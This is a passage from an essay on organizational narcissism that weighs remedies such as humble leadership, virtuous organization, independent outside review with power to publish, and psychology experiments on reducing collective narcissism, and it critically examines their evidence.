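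Self-questioning also makes a good advertisement. A company can tell applicants that its people "question everything", and they may really hold a searching discussion every Friday. To judge whether the discussions do more than attract applicants, an observer can ask which decisions came out of them and who lost a budget or a favourite project as a result.

### Virtue and humility

Duchon and Drake describe what a virtuous organization would look like, relying largely on the management scholars Geoff Moore and Ron Beadle. Its members remember the activity the organization exists to carry on, which for the charity is supplying water. They pursue profit and reputation only as far as that activity needs them. Power is balanced, so that no group's wishes automatically come first, and people can argue about decisions on the basis of facts. The organization can resist corrupting pressure from the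 institutions around it.

Some of this advice is specific enough to try. The charity could give villagers a vote on the repair budget, which would reduce donors' control over it. It could also turn down an award that is given for new wells regardless of how many have broken.

But Duchon and Drake did not test whether organizations with these features behave better, and they don't explain how an organization acquires them. They also say that an extreme narcissist is "fundamentally incapable" of accepting the authority of standards. So their list describes a healthy organization but offers no way to correct the organizations that most need it.

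A company can also easily claim virtues it doesn't practice. Duchon and Drake open their article with a remark by Larry Brilliant, then head of Google's philanthropic arm, that companies can be virtuous. It is useful to ask when a company that claims virtue last gave up some reputation or money to do its work properly, and whether outsiders heard about it from the company's own press office.

Humility has more research behind it, although most of that research is about leaders. Owens and Hekman's *Modeling How to Grow* draws on interviews with 55 leaders from many kinds of organization and concludes that humble leaders show their followers how to grow. Researchers usually judge a leader's humility by whether they see themselves accurately, appreciate other people's strengths and show that they can learn from others. These traits are nearly the opposites of several signs in the table.

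A meta-analysis of 53 studies with 16,534 participants linked humble leadership to followers' trust (a correlation of 0.62), commitment (0.56) and creativity (0.39). In three further studies of 607 people in 161 teams, researchers examined whether leaders' humility spreads to the team and improves its work. These results are encouraging for anyone choosing a manager, but they provide little evidence about whether the organization's opinion of itself becomes more accurate. The same meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.48 between humble leadership and identification with the organization, and employees who identify strongly are sometimes readier to do wrong on its behalf. A modest chief executive may strengthen employees' attachment to an organization that still overrates itself.

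Leaders who have learned that people admire humility will perform it, for instance by telling the same story about an early mistake in every interview. Accuracy is harder to fake, so before the next staff survey or safety audit, the board can ask the chief executive to write down the score she expects, then compare it with the result. If she guesses far too high every year, such as 80 when the auditors give 62, she overrates the organization despite her modest manner.

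### Outside review with power to publish

All of these remedies depend on people inside the organization wanting them. An outside reviewer who can publish without permission doesn't depend on that, because the people whose self-esteem is at stake no longer decide what others find out. Managers also have less to gain from denial when they know a report is coming out anyway.

This argument rests on how the defences are supposed to work. Theorists of organizational narcissism haven't tested it, and outside evaluators began working at AI companies too recently to provide much evidence. Arthur Andersen is a warning, as an outside auditor that had consulting fees to protect. The power to publish does little good if the reviewer needs the client's goodwill, so it matters who chooses the reviewer, who pays, and whether the organization can end the contract after a bad report.

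Review may also make the attitude worse. One basic assumption of the theory in Golec de Zavala's *The Psychology of Collective Narcissism* is that the belief rises when something threatens the group's image. The manuscript *A Case of Mistaken Identity* reports that one trigger is outsiders mistaking the group for a historical rival. A reviewer who lumps the ferry company together with its most hated competitor could therefore set off resentment that would have been easy to avoid by describing the same findings better.

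A fair report that leads to new steering gear for the ferries would be a success, even if it left the staff feeling more misunderstood than before.

Companies can boast about outside review more easily than about anything else on this list, because letting critics in is admirable. An observer can check whether the announcement of the review gets more publicity than its findings, how many recommendations the company has carried out after a year, and whether the reviewers who wrote the harshest report are still there.

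### Experiments on collective narcissism

Psychologists have tried to reduce collective narcissism, or the hostility that goes with it, with mixed results. Their experiments concern nations rather than employers.

One idea is that people overrate their group to make up for having little control over their own lives. Cichocka, Golec de Zavala and colleagues (2017), in *Personal control decreases narcissistic but increases non-narcissistic in-group positivity*, asked 105 people, nearly all of them American, to recall a threatening event. Half recalled one they had controlled and half one they had not. Collective narcissism averaged 2.24 on a six-point scale among those who recalled having control and 2.60 among those who recalled lacking it. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but it grew to 0.48 points and became significant once the researchers adjusted for how strongly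 people identified with their country.

They then tried happy events, with 154 Americans and a third group that got no instructions about control. Again the groups' averages differed reliably only after adjustment. But this difference was no longer significant when the researchers put back the participants they had removed for answering too fast. Recalling a controlled event also didn't measurably change how much control people said they had, which weakens the case that control was the cause.

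The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since the two attitudes overlap. However, the researchers measured identification after people had recalled the event, and recalling it may have changed their identification too. Adjusting for it therefore loses part of the benefit of random assignment. Without adjustment, pooling the two experiments gives a difference of about 0.29 points between low and high control, with a plausible range from roughly zero to 0.57. Testing an effect that size properly would take about 200 people in each group, around four times as many as these experiments had.

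The survey results in the same paper are also inconsistent. Among 1,083 Poles, those who felt more in control scored slightly lower on collective narcissism (a correlation of −0.10). In a later survey of 398 Poles, the simple correlation was positive, contrary to what the researchers expected. A company may have good reasons to give its staff more say over their work, but it can't count on this making them less conceited about the company.

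Others have tried mindfulness, the practice of attending to one's experience without judging it, to change the reaction to insults without changing the belief itself. Hase, Behnke and colleagues (2021), in *Distress and retaliatory aggression in response to witnessing intergroup exclusion are greater*, tested 153 Polish students whose scores on collective narcissism were either very low or very high. The students watched members of a minority leave Poles out of a computer ball game. High scorers were more distressed and more aggressive afterwards. The researchers told some students to observe their thoughts and feelings as passing events. Among high scorers, this seemed to increase emotional arousal, judging by their heartbeat, and the researchers warned that the technique may be counterproductive for them. An earlier online study found a small benefit from a different exercise, in which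 people direct their attention through the body.

Adding gratitude seems to work better. In a nationally representative sample of 569 Polish adults, ten minutes of mindful gratitude did not reduce anti-Semitism, but it weakened the link between anti-Semitism and collective narcissism. In a preregistered trial with 219 adults, six weeks of daily practice with a phone app reduced several prejudices, as well as their link with collective narcissism, compared with people on a waiting list. They knew they had received no treatment, which can make the app look more effective than it is. Even if the practice helps employees feel calmer about a hostile audit, they may still not read it.

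A third proposal is to make people happier with their group without the grievance that marks collective narcissism. *Collective Narcissism and In-Group Satisfaction Predict Opposite Attitudes Toward Refugees* recommends policies that strengthen satisfaction with the group, because satisfied members saw less hostility in outsiders, though the evidence is correlational. *Investigating Motivations Underlying Collective Narcissism and In-group Identification* similarly found that people who belong to a group for reasons of their own tend to have a secure attachment to it, while collective narcissism is associated with outside pressures and rewards. A large company could test this at little expense by having half its teams spend an hour a month hearing from people their work has helped, while the other half hear about the company's awards.

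The company's leaders may well prefer the awards, and any of these programmes can end up as mere publicity, such as a photograph of meditating staff in the annual report. If the programme has worked, the company should answer the next warning about the thing it is proudest of sooner than it answered earlier ones.
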